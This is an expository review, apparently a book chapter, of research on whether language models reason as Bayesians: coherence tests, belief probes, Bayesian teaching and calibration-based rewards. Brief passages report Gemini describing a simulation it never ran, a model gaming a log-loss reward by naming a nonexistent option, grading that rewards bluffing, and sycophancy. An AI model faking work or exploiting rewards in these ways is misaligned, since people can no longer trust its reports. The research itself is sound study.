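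Zhu and Griffiths suggest that implicit Bayesian inference could explain these errors. A Bayesian who has only a rough impression of each probability might move each estimate towards 0.5 to allow for error. Suppose her impressions are 0.2 for rain with wind, 0.2 for rain without wind and 0.4 for rain. If she moves each one a fifth of the way to 0.5, she gets 0.26, 0.26 and 0.42. Each adjustment is sensible on its own, but the first two estimates now add up to 0.52 instead of matching the 0.42 for rain.

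The Dutch-book tests by Filbry and colleagues used newer models and questions about real future events. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 2.5 32B. The researchers checked three rules with ten scenarios each. These are some of Gemini's answers from separate chats, with its reasoning set to low:

| Rule | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation must add up to 100% | China blockades or quarantines Taiwan before September 2026: 35% | China does not: 88% |
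| A narrower claim can't be more probable than a broader one | Russia controls at least 70% of Donbass at the end of October 2026: 60% | Russia controls at least 75%: 80% |
| Rewording a question shouldn't change the answer | At least 1,000 people die in direct conflict between India and Pakistan before 2027: 3% | The death toll reaches four figures: 10% |

When the questions came in separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions came in one chat, Gemini broke a rule in 10% of scenarios and Gemma in one of thirty.

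The cross-chat figures probably make the models look somewhat less consistent than they are. The researchers counted any difference, however small, as a violation and sampled the answers with some randomness, so a model might have failed the rewording test even if both wordings had been identical. The single-chat figures make the models look better than they are, because a model that can see it has just said 35% can get 65% by subtraction, whether or not 35% was a reasonable answer.

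### Does updating improve with size?

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested self-consistency by measuring the probability a model gives to a whole phrase, without asking it for any numbers. In one set of texts, about novelists, the prior comes from the probability that "My favourite author is" continues with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare". The posterior comes from the probability of the same continuation after "I prefer reading social observers". The likelihood comes from the probability of that phrase about social observers when it follows the sentence naming the author.

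Under Bayes' rule, the log odds for each pair of authors should change by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between this expected change and the observed change over 6,460 cases. A perfect Bayesian would score 1. The researchers tested models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5) with up to about 15 billion weights and no instruction tuning. The coefficient ranged from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen, and it rose with size in every family except between one pair of GPT-2 models.

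An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite, that larger models are less coherent. It used a different measure, the average squared difference between the expected and observed changes. Two invented models show how the measures can disagree:

| | Expected changes in log odds | Observed changes | Average squared error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid model | −0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.2, 0, −0.2 | 0.11 | −1 |
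| Bold model | −3, 0, 3 | −1.5, 0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The timid model always moves in the wrong direction, yet it has the lower error because it barely distinguishes between the hypotheses. Imran and colleagues point out that a model which gave every token the same probability would have zero error. This is a good reason to drop squared error as a measure of coherence. But correlation also misses some errors, since the bold model gets a perfect score even though it moves only half as far as it should.

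The real models resembled the bold one in this respect. For the models in the paper's main table, the slope of observed against expected changes was between 0.30 and 0.48, while a perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1. Taken at face value, their probabilities changed less than half as much as Bayes' rule requires. Measurement error may explain some of the shortfall, since random error in the expected changes flattens a fitted slope, and those changes depend on the exact wording of a whole phrase. The slope was lowest for the least probable phrases, where such errors are plausibly largest.

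A score below 1 also doesn't prove that a model's probabilities for text are incoherent. The probability axioms allow a model to give "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading social observers" a different probability from the same two sentences in reverse order, because they are different texts. The coefficient measures how far a model treats both orders as describing the same person. Larger models did better, but even for the best of them about a quarter of the changes went in the wrong direction.

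### When the model's own likelihoods are wrong

Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take account of evidence and measured how far each one deviated from Bayes' rule. Some were nearly Bayesian, while others seemed to follow a learned heuristic. The heuristics often did better on the task than posteriors that a program calculated exactly from the model's own priors and likelihoods. The researchers conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is inaccurate.

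Suppose a symptom occurs in 60% of people with a disease and 30% of people without it, but a model puts these figures at 95% and 5%. With a prior of 0.5, the correct posterior for someone with the symptom is 0.67, while Bayes' rule applied to the model's figures gives 0.95. If the model answers 0.75, it is inconsistent with its own figures but much closer to the truth. As with tempered updating, changing a probability less than Bayes' rule requires can reduce the error caused by bad hypotheses.

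But a model's mistakes don't reliably cancel out. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* (2025) found that models deviated so far from Bayes' rule that their priors were often more accurate than their posteriors, even though the posteriors took account of extra information. Whether applying Bayes' rule exactly helps therefore depends on how accurate the likelihoods are. In Filbry's game of twenty questions, a program that applied the rule to the models' likelihoods did much better than the models' direct judgments. Those likelihoods concerned facts that models tend to know, such as whether a given animal swims.

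### With room to calculate

Filbry and colleagues also built an external test, ProteinWorld, with invented names and random numbers so that no model could have seen the problems. Each world has eight kinds of protein and six possible experiments. The prompt gives the prior, the probability distributions that relate proteins to measurements, and the results so far. The model must then state a probability for each kind of protein. In the simple version, each experiment reveals the exact value of one trait, and the values of each trait follow a bell curve for each kind of protein.

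In a smaller example with four proteins, equally likely at first, one measurement came out at −1.47. Two of the proteins almost never produce such a value. For the other two, Xylocorein and Nebulase, the heights of the bell curves at that point are 0.354 and 0.012, so their posteriors are 0.967 and 0.033. Without written reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357. It favoured the right protein, but at odds of less than 2 to 1 when the evidence supported 29 to 1. With reasoning turned on, it wrote out the formula, calculated each height, and gave exactly the right posteriors.

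The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4, Qwen 3.6 35B and two sizes of Gemma 4, all without reasoning. After a few experiments, all five models' probabilities were far from the correct posteriors, and the weaker models did no better than guessing. These errors mattered because the models also chose which experiment to run next. By the end, they gave the true protein over 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian who chose her own experiments.

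Three of the five models have a reasoning mode. With it on, their answers in the simple version were close to exact regardless of how many experiments they were given, and Gemma 4 31B identified proteins as well as the ideal Bayesian did. Most of the remaining errors came from arithmetic mistakes or from running out of space before finishing. The models also often rechecked a correct answer for thousands of tokens.

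Reasoning also helped in the game twenty questions, where Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly self-consistent for up to ten questions. This comparison is less reliable because part of the improvement might come from a change in how the researchers measured credences. They used the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No" for models without reasoning, but had the reasoning models write their probabilities down.

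The hard version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the answer. Each trait depends on earlier ones through squares and products, and the experiments are noisy, so even an expert would need to simulate many random cases. The table gives Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers to one such problem after two experiments:

| Protein | Reference answer | Reasoning and Python | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate |
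|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 36% | 37% | 10% | 55% |
| Glycorectin | 22% | 21% | 1% | 45% |
| Luminase | 16% | 15% | 4% | 0% |
| Somatoplexin | 26% | 27% | 85% | 0% |

With reasoning alone, Gemini set up the problem correctly and named simulation as the right method. It couldn't run a simulation but reasoned as if it had, and its final probabilities bore little relation to the correct posterior. When told not to simulate, it replaced whole distributions with their averages and wrongly ruled out two proteins. That error is especially harmful for a Bayesian, because no later evidence can raise a credence of zero. Given a Python environment, Gemini wrote a correct simulation with a million samples per protein, and the small remaining differences from the correct posterior are consistent with sampling error. Gemma 4 31B didn't invent a simulation when it had no tools, so not all reasoning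 models fail this way.

Some developers have assumed that models can't update reliably and have written programs to do it for them. One such system, BED-LLM, asks a model only what the answer to a given question would be for a given animal, then combines the answers itself. Filbry and colleagues found that three current reasoning models played twenty questions about as well without this help, and sometimes better.

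In the hard version, only one model had tools, and Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025. More capable models have appeared since, so current systems can probably do at least this well.

### Inferring a cause without using it

*BayesBench*, by Samanta and colleagues, separates two steps that Bayes' rule connects. In the film task, a model infers the user's type from past ratings and predicts a rating for another film. The table shows how far the models' probabilities were from the Bayesian ones after the models had read the ratings, from 0 (a perfect match) to 100 (no overlap).

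| Model | Distance for the user's type | Distance for the next rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 61.9 | 39.7 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 51.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The largest model in each family was the most Bayesian about the user's type but the least Bayesian about the rating. Overconfidence could produce this pattern. If a model puts nearly all its probability on one rating, its forecast will be far from a Bayesian forecast that spreads probability over several, even if that rating is a sensible prediction.

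A medical task suggests that overconfidence isn't the whole explanation. Each simulated patient described their symptoms accurately, exaggerated them, played them down, or insisted on a diagnosis of their own. A good judge of urgency would take the patient's style into account, since "the worst pain ever" means less from someone who exaggerates. The strongest models gave the patient's true style a probability of about 0.80 by the middle of the conversation. Yet several models judged urgency more accurately when the researchers added the model's own guess about the style to the prompt. The models could therefore infer the style, but didn't make full use of that inference when it wasn't in the prompt.

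Samanta and colleagues read these credences directly from the probabilities of the answer options, with no written reasoning first. Their results therefore belong with the failures without reasoning in Filbry's results, and they don't show how well the same models would have done if they had written out the calculation first.

### Many rounds of evidence

Games test updating over a longer run. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three games. In one, both players repeatedly choose between two actions, and the opponent picks each action with a fixed probability that the model has to infer. The other two are a version of poker and a game in which the players try to work out who doesn't know a secret word.

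The researchers asked each model about the hidden facts and also trained linear probes to predict them from its activations. In four of five comparisons, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers. The comparison favours the probes because they, unlike the models, were trained on hundreds of games with the true answers. But a similar predictor trained only on the information in the prompt did much worse on harder questions, such as the opponent's type, so the models had done some of the inference themselves.

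Even these decoded beliefs gave extra weight to the first and latest rounds, and they drifted away from Bayesian updating as a game went on. Since the drift appears in the activations, the models' difficulty isn't just in putting a probability into words.

*AGM-Bench* tests a related skill with plain beliefs instead of probabilities. It is based on Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson's (AGM) theory of belief revision, which says that when new information contradicts one's beliefs, one should accept it, remain consistent, and give up no more than necessary. Seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, usually accepted new information and avoided contradictions, but they often changed beliefs that it didn't affect. Over several revisions, they also kept using information that had been withdrawn. The two reasoning models did better than ordinary chat models on single revisions,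 but worsened faster over several.

That seems to conflict with the steady accuracy of Filbry's reasoning models over many experiments, but two differences between the tasks may explain it. In ProteinWorld, the prompt listed every result each time, so a model could recalculate from the beginning without carrying a belief forward. Also, no result turned out to be false. The withdrawal tests measure something that Bayes' rule in its usual form doesn't cover, because a reasoner who has conditionalized on E gives it credence 1 and can't lower that credence by conditionalizing again.

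### Too much weight or too little

Language models can update too much as well as too little. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) investigated why prior knowledge helped reasoning models so little when they searched for good biochemical designs. It found that the models overreacted to data rather than holding too firmly to their prior beliefs. Their beliefs changed most after the first results, which seemed to overwrite most of the prior, and later changes were more reasonable.

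A large first change in belief can be consistent with Bayes' rule. With a uniform prior over a coin's bias, a Bayesian's forecast of heads moves from 0.50 to 0.67 after one head and only to 0.75 after a second. The evidence for overreaction is that the models' beliefs moved further than a rational agent's would have. Overreaction matters for systems that use belief changes as a signal, such as AutoDiscovery, which directs its search for scientific findings towards results that greatly shift a language model's beliefs. If the model gives up its priors too easily, ordinary results will look like discoveries. Chen and colleagues propose using their measure of deviation from Bayes' rule to diagnose problems in systems built on a model's inferences.

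Models can also underreact to evidence. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain asked Llama 3.1 70B about an opponent's hand in two-player poker. A Bayesian would combine how common each hand is with the evidence from the opponent's bets. On average, the model's answers were slightly closer to a calculation that ignored the bets than to one that included them. The difference in distance was only 0.014 on a scale from 0 to about 1, so the answers didn't match either calculation well. The model also neglected the base rates of different hands.

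*Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters* (Zhang, Yang and Wang, 2025) describes models' updates as roughly Bayesian but with a discount on evidence. Such a discount might explain why some models lose track of a prior or an early result, but it wouldn't explain a failure to learn from a bet that has just happened. Perhaps models overreact to plain measurements and underreact to events whose implications they have to work out, but too few studies have compared the two kinds of evidence to be sure.

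### The user's opinion as evidence

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Some agreement is right from a Bayesian point of view, because users often know things. Suppose a model has credence 0.9 in a claim, and a user who is right about such questions 70% of the time says it is false. The odds fall from 9 to 9 × 3/7, or about 3.9, and the credence falls to 0.79. If the user repeats the objection twice more without adding anything, the credence should hardly change further. A model that treated each repetition as independent evidence would lower its credence to 0.62 and then to 0.41.

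How to respond correctly to a claim depends on how reliable its source is, as *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) shows for a stated probability. Suppose a friend tells Anna that a coin lands heads 80% of the time. Anna has credence 0.5 that her friend is right, and if the friend is wrong, she considers every possible bias equally likely. Her forecast of heads is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. If the first three flips are tails, her credence that her friend is right falls to 0.03 and her forecast to 0.22. If she had been certain that her friend was right, she would forecast 0.80 even after a hundred tails.

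*BASIL* (2025) uses this idea to separate sycophancy from reasonable deference. It obtains a model's probability before and after the user gives an opinion, then compares the second with the posterior that Bayes' rule implies from the model's own estimates. This is fairer than counting every change in probability as a fault. But like all tests of self-consistency, it would pass a model whose estimates were consistently wrong, such as one that rated users as nearly infallible and so agreed with almost everything they said.

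Samanta and colleagues found a bias towards the user that doesn't depend on such estimates. They took 100 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models either read the facts in order or learned them in conversation with a simulated poster. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault, especially early on. Larger models reduced the bias as more facts emerged, but smaller ones mostly kept it. The bias raised the models' error when the forum had blamed the poster and lowered it when the forum hadn't, so average accuracy changed little for most models. An apologetic or defensive tone from the poster had no clear effect on the verdict, though it affected how the models replied.

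Because of social norms, a model can also disapprove of judgments that it makes itself. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated experiments in which people had used base rates, such as the share of pilots who are men, but condemned others for doing so. GPT-4o and Claude gave posteriors close to those implied by their own priors and likelihoods. But Claude gave the lowest possible fairness score every time it rated a person who made such a judgment.

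The condemnation is coherent, since someone can think a judgment is probably correct and still think it unfair to act on it. The evidence that the models used base rates is also weak. In the experiment with the fairness ratings, 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, meaning that the model had assigned the evidence zero probability under one hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior of 1 or 0 whatever the base rate, so a model could match it while ignoring base rates.

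### Does calculating on request count?

A model's ability to apply Bayes' rule when asked may not be enough to call it a Bayesian reasoner. A student who passes a statistics exam may still neglect base rates in daily life. The prompts in ProteinWorld supplied the hypotheses, the prior and the likelihoods, which are the parts a real investigator finds hardest.

On the other hand, conditionalization requires only that credences change as if the reasoner had followed it. A written calculation goes further by stating the prior and likelihoods and deriving the posterior from them. Filbry's models also used their posteriors to choose experiments, and they chose better when the posteriors were more accurate. In twenty questions, the models had to come up with the animals themselves, and reasoning still helped. For problems like these, it seems fair to call the model and its written reasoning together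 approximately Bayesian. One still has to check the calculation, since Gemini also described a sound Bayesian method when it reported its imaginary simulation.

It is much less clear that models act on Bayesian credences when nobody asks for a probability. *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions* found that in many cases models placed prediction-market bets in the opposite direction from the one their stated confidence implied. For example, a model that gives an event a probability of 0.7 should buy, not sell, a $0.60 ticket that pays $1 if the event happens. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, found signs that models' decisions depend on information that their stated probabilities leave out. If so, a model may state a correct posterior without acting on it.

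In the games that Sobotka and colleagues studied, acting optimally on the beliefs decoded from a model's activations would have earned more than the model's actual choices in about 95% of cases. Adding those beliefs to the prompt affected the models' choices but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. In at least one game, though, the prompt allowed only a single-letter reply, and a model might have played better if it could have worked out the best move in writing first.

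## Does training on true answers make a language model more Bayesian?

Most of the earlier tests used models with no special training for the task. A developer who wants a model to update better could fine-tune it on correct answers and hope that it learns to weigh the evidence. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests this method, called oracle training, on the flight task and compares it with Bayesian teaching, in which a model learns to copy the guesses of a Bayesian program.

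### Learning what a traveller wants

Each flight in the task has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price. Each simulated user gives every feature a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user whose weights are all zero leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the model is given three flights, recommends one, and is then told which one the user prefers. After each round, the researchers also test it on 100 new sets of three flights without revealing the answers.

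The Bayesian Assistant, a Bayesian program, starts by assigning equal probability to each of 624 possible users. Each choice rules out the users who would have chosen differently. The program then averages the weights of the remaining users and recommends the flight that scores highest on those averages. It is right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five.

Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, was right 37% of the time after one round and still 37% after five, where random guessing would score 33%. Some larger models did better. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51%, slightly ahead of the human participants at 47%. Gemma didn't improve when the researchers asked it to think step by step or gave it thirty rounds. Even when they put the Assistant's beliefs about the user into the prompt, Gemma recommended the right flight only 38% of the time, so inferring the user's tastes wasn't its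 only difficulty. None of these models had training in long written reasoning, which made a large difference in the tests by Filbry and colleagues.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three models on 6,240 conversations, ten for each user. In oracle training, the assistant in the conversation always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In Bayesian teaching, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The table gives each model's accuracy after one round and after five.

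| Model | Before fine-tuning | Oracle training | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

Training on true answers made the models more Bayesian. Their answers began to improve as evidence came in, and they agreed with the Assistant more often than before. But they learned more from training on the Assistant's guesses, even though many were wrong.

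The models also improved on tasks outside their training. Gemma's final accuracy at recommending hotels was 37% before fine-tuning, 53% after oracle training on flights and 66% after Bayesian teaching. On a shopping task with descriptions of real products, the figures were 54%, 61% and 73%, while a version of Gemma trained directly on shopping reached 84%. Bayesian teaching had no significant advantage over oracle training for Qwen on the shopping task.

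Two of the researchers took this as a sign that language models can internalise the core principles of Bayesian inference (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*). But the evidence is narrower, because the tasks with flights, hotels and shirts all require inferring someone's tastes from a few choices. A model could learn to do this without getting any better at judging whether a coin is fair or interpreting a medical test.

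The researchers also tested the models on choices made by 500 people, who picked the flight that fitted their stated preferences only about 60% of the time. The models trained to copy the Bayesian Assistant did better than the Assistant itself. The Assistant is built on the assumption that users never make mistakes, so one careless choice can permanently rule out a person's real preferences. The models had apparently learned its general approach without that assumption.

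### Inside the fine-tuned models

A model might recommend the right flights without holding anything like the Assistant's beliefs. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore tested the same fine-tuned models against four requirements. The model has to act like the Assistant, represent the Assistant's beliefs, act on those beliefs, and use expected utility to turn them into a choice. Their main results are for Gemma.

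On the first requirement, the model agreed with the Assistant's recommendation 84% of the time after Bayesian teaching and 69% after oracle training. The order of the earlier rounds did not significantly affect either version, though it did affect many models in the coin-flip studies. The Bayesian-taught model also made more sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Assistant, it gave the Assistant's second choice an average probability of 52% and its last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the oracle-trained model.

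For the second requirement, the researchers trained linear probes to recover the Assistant's credences about each of the user's four weights. The probes began to work about a third of the way through the network. Their error, measured as the KL divergence from the Assistant's credences before the last round, was 0.25 for the Bayesian-taught model and 0.40 for the oracle-trained one. A uniform guess would have scored between 0.62 and 0.77, depending on the feature. The probes recovered little from the original Gemma, so both kinds of fine-tuning had made the model represent the user's tastes more clearly.

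Testing the third requirement takes an intervention. To make the model believe that a user prefers long flights, for example, the researchers averaged its activations over the 500 training conversations in which the Assistant held that belief most strongly. They then blended this average into the model's activations for a new conversation, just after the user's fourth choice. They also made the corresponding change to the Assistant's beliefs, which changed its recommendation in about a third of conversations. A model that acts on its beliefs should switch to the same flight as the Assistant in those conversations and keep its original choice in the others.

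Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the success rates for the two groups, so a model that ignored the edit would score 0.5. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77 and the oracle-trained model 0.52. A random edit of the same size had almost no effect. When they put the Bayesian-taught model's beliefs into the oracle-trained model, its score rose to 0.61, well below 0.77.

This is good evidence that the Bayesian-taught Gemma uses its beliefs. It is weaker evidence that the oracle-trained version doesn't, because the researchers had chosen the location and strength of the edit to suit the Bayesian-taught model. The effect was also smaller in Llama, and in Qwen the edit worked little better than chance even after Bayesian teaching.

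To test the fourth requirement, they applied the Assistant's decision rule to each model's decoded beliefs and checked how often the resulting choice matched the Assistant's.

| Gemma's training | Agreement of its own choices | Agreement when the Assistant's rule uses its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian teaching | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Oracle training | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The oracle-trained model evidently had more information about the user than its recommendations reflected. About 0.08 of the 0.15 gap between the two models' own choices comes from better beliefs, and 0.07 from better use of them. The pattern was much the same in Llama, but both versions of Qwen gained about equally from the Assistant's rule.

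The Bayesian-taught model could combine the rounds in two ways that give the same posterior. It could update after each round and carry the result forward, or it could look back over all the rounds at the end. In a further experiment, the researchers blocked some of the network's attention so that information could flow in only one of these ways. Agreement with the Assistant fell from 0.84 to 0.56 when the model could only update round by round, and to 0.68 when it could only look back. The model therefore seems to rely more on looking back over the conversation than on keeping a running posterior.

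### Why do true answers teach less?

Oracle training uses log loss on the user's real choices. This kind of training estimates the posterior predictive, as *Everything Is Prediction* notes. With unlimited data, an ideal oracle-trained model would assign each flight the probability that the user will choose it.

Recommending the most probable flight would then give the highest possible accuracy, which the Bayesian Assistant doesn't quite achieve. Suppose half the remaining users care only about price and half only about duration. One flight is cheap and slow, another is fast and expensive, and the third is slightly better than halfway between them on both features. The third flight has the best average score, so the Assistant recommends it, although none of these users would choose it. So in the limit, oracle training should do at least as well as copying the Assistant, but for Gemma it did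 15 percentage points worse.

The most natural explanation is that true answers are noisy. Each one is the choice of a single user, in effect drawn at random from all the users who fit the conversation so far, whereas the Assistant's guess averages over all of them. After one round, the Assistant's best guess is right 58% of the time, so in the other 42% of cases oracle training pushes the model towards a different flight. Suppose only two flights are plausible, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. It would take about 65 true answers for the more probable flight to have a 95% chance of coming up more often, but a single guess from the Assistant identifies it. The same conversation hardly ever recurs, so the network has to average out the noise across similar conversations.

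One of Qiu's control experiments supports this explanation, although its purpose was different. The researchers wondered whether the Assistant's mistakes helped simply by preventing overfitting. They repeated oracle training but replaced the true answer with a random wrong one 40% of the time. If a user chooses a flight with probability p, that flight now appears as the training answer with probability

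0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p

Gemma's final accuracy fell from 61% to 45%. With only 6,240 conversations, noise in the answers clearly caused a large drop. With unlimited data, the noise wouldn't change the model's recommendations, because the flight with the highest p still comes up most often.

A consistent teacher can be useful even when it is somewhat wrong. Qiu and colleagues gave the Assistant a prior opposite to Gemma's, so that if Gemma's prior was that users want cheap flights, the Assistant's was that they want expensive ones. Gemma scored 66% after training to copy this Assistant, which was higher than its score after training on true answers.

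The oracle-trained model also appears to have been overconfident, which suggests that it was far from minimizing its training loss. It gave its chosen flight an average probability of 0.72 in Tsvilodub's tests, but it was right only 61% of the time in Qiu's. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but if the model had learned the posterior predictive, its average confidence would have matched its accuracy.

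Qiu and colleagues report that fine-tuning on more examples brought no significant improvement, which counts against the noise explanation. They don't specify which kind of training they tried this with, but if it was oracle training, noise can't be the main problem, because more data would have averaged it out.

Oracle training may also work less well because its conversations contain no corrections. The assistant in them is never mistaken, so the model never sees a user reject a recommendation and name a different flight. In testing, the model makes many mistakes and has to learn from the user's corrections. The conversations used for Bayesian teaching include many corrections. The conversations in the experiment with random errors did too, and the results were poor, but the added noise may have outweighed any benefit from practice with corrections.

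The Assistant names one flight in the same way whether it is nearly certain or nearly indifferent, so its guesses don't show its uncertainty. Van Steenkiste and Linzen had expected these guesses to teach a model to maintain uncertainty. A model might learn to allow for several possible users because that helps it predict the guesses, but that also helps it predict the users' choices.

Three experiments could separate these explanations:

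- Researchers could run oracle training on a hundred times as many conversations. If noise is the cause, the gap should shrink steadily.
- They could take the conversations from Bayesian teaching, with all their corrections, and change only the answer the model has to predict at each point. If unfamiliar conversations are the cause, true answers should then work about as well as the Assistant's guesses.
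- They could draw twenty users from the posterior after each conversation and train on all their choices. A single draw is statistically the same as a true answer. If noise is the cause, training on twenty draws should come much closer to Bayesian teaching.

### Copying beliefs as well as choices

A Bayesian teacher can also show its intermediate beliefs. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) studied puzzles in which the model must choose what questions to ask before it answers. Their teacher keeps an approximate posterior and asks the question it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy the teacher's questions and answers, either alone or with a written summary of the teacher's beliefs at each step.

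| Puzzle | Before training | Copies actions | Copies actions and written beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out three hidden circuits (success rate) | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Find a user's favourite among 40 films (success rate) | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Guess a secret word (average attempts, fewer is better) | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Copying actions was enough in the circuit puzzle, where the replies to the model's questions are parts of the solution. The film puzzle requires the model to infer the user's tastes and then compare 40 films. The model trained only on actions asked fairly informative questions, and a program that did the Bayesian calculation on its conversations recovered much of the teacher's success. But the model itself couldn't turn what it had learned into a recommendation. The oracle-trained flight model had a milder form of this problem.

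A more exact teacher helped on one puzzle and hurt on another. On the film puzzle, a more accurate posterior raised the success rate of a model trained on written beliefs from 0.35 to 0.41. On the circuit puzzle, replacing the approximate teacher with an exact one lowered the action-copying model's success rate from 0.92 to 0.64. Li and colleagues suspect that the exact teacher chose less predictably between equally good questions, which made it harder to copy. This would fit the noise explanation, but they trained only one model for each condition and didn't test their suspicion directly.

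They also included no models trained on true answers, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from the Bayesian calculations. However, models that copied a non-Bayesian teacher, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B, solved almost none of the circuit or film puzzles, because that teacher was itself poor at them.

Unlike the flight models, these models didn't transfer their skill. Li and colleagues trained models on two kinds of puzzle and tested them on the third, in all three combinations, and found no improvement over the original Llama. Flights and hotels are much more alike than films and circuits, which probably explains the difference.

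### Rewards for being right

Fine-tuning gives a model an answer to copy. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer and receives a reward, often one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this grading encourages guessing. If a model assigns an answer a 30% probability of being correct, its expected score is 0.3 points for giving that answer and zero for saying it doesn't know.

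"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. A correct answer earns one point, and abstaining earns zero. With a threshold of 75%, an error loses three points. A guess at 30% confidence then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, and answering is better than abstaining only above 75% confidence. This discourages bluffing, but the model's choice to answer or abstain shows only whether its credence is above or below the threshold.

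A scoring rule can reward the credence itself. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model state an answer and its confidence q that the answer is right. The reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)²

where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier penalty. If an answer has probability p of being right, the best confidence to report is p, which gives an average Brier penalty of p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

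One might expect log loss to work equally well, because it is also a proper scoring rule. But combining it with a point for correctness creates a loophole, as the expected rewards for an honest model show:

| Probability that the answer is right | Reward with Brier penalty | Reward with log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

With log loss, a model whose best answer would be right half the time scores better by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Giving its best answer scores better only if that answer's chance of being right is above about 65%.

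Damani and colleagues confirmed this on a toy task in which the model predicted a hard-to-foresee choice. Under log loss, the model soon learned to name an option that didn't exist and give it zero confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated but never right. With the Brier penalty, it was right 34% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its success rate by about 0.02 on average.

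*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the Brier penalty works because it is bounded, whereas log loss can grow without limit. But boundedness isn't enough. If the penalty has weight λ, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of p − λp(1 − p). With a weight of 3, an attempt with a 30% chance of success would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 3 × 0.21 = −0.33, and the loophole would reopen. The expected reward rises with p over the whole range from 0 to 1 only if λ is at most 1, so the weight of 1 that Damani and colleagues used is the largest safe value.

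A reward like this can make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. But like other training that scores only final answers, it rewards Bayesian updating only to the extent that updating makes the final number more accurate.

### What preference training does to calibration

Preference training rewards a model for responses that people like. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" (2023) provides early evidence that this may harm calibration. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for its answers closely matched how often they were right. After further training, which included rewards based on human preferences, the average gap between probability and accuracy rose from 0.007 to 0.074.

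A simple example shows how this training could make a language model overconfident even if people always prefer correct answers. Developers usually penalise a model for moving too far from its original probabilities. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a calibrated model gives answer A a probability of 0.7 and answer B 0.3, and a correct answer earns one point. The expected rewards are then also 0.7 and 0.3. With β = 0.2, training multiplies the odds on A by e² ≈ 7.4 and raises its probability to about 0.95, although A is still right only 70% of the time.

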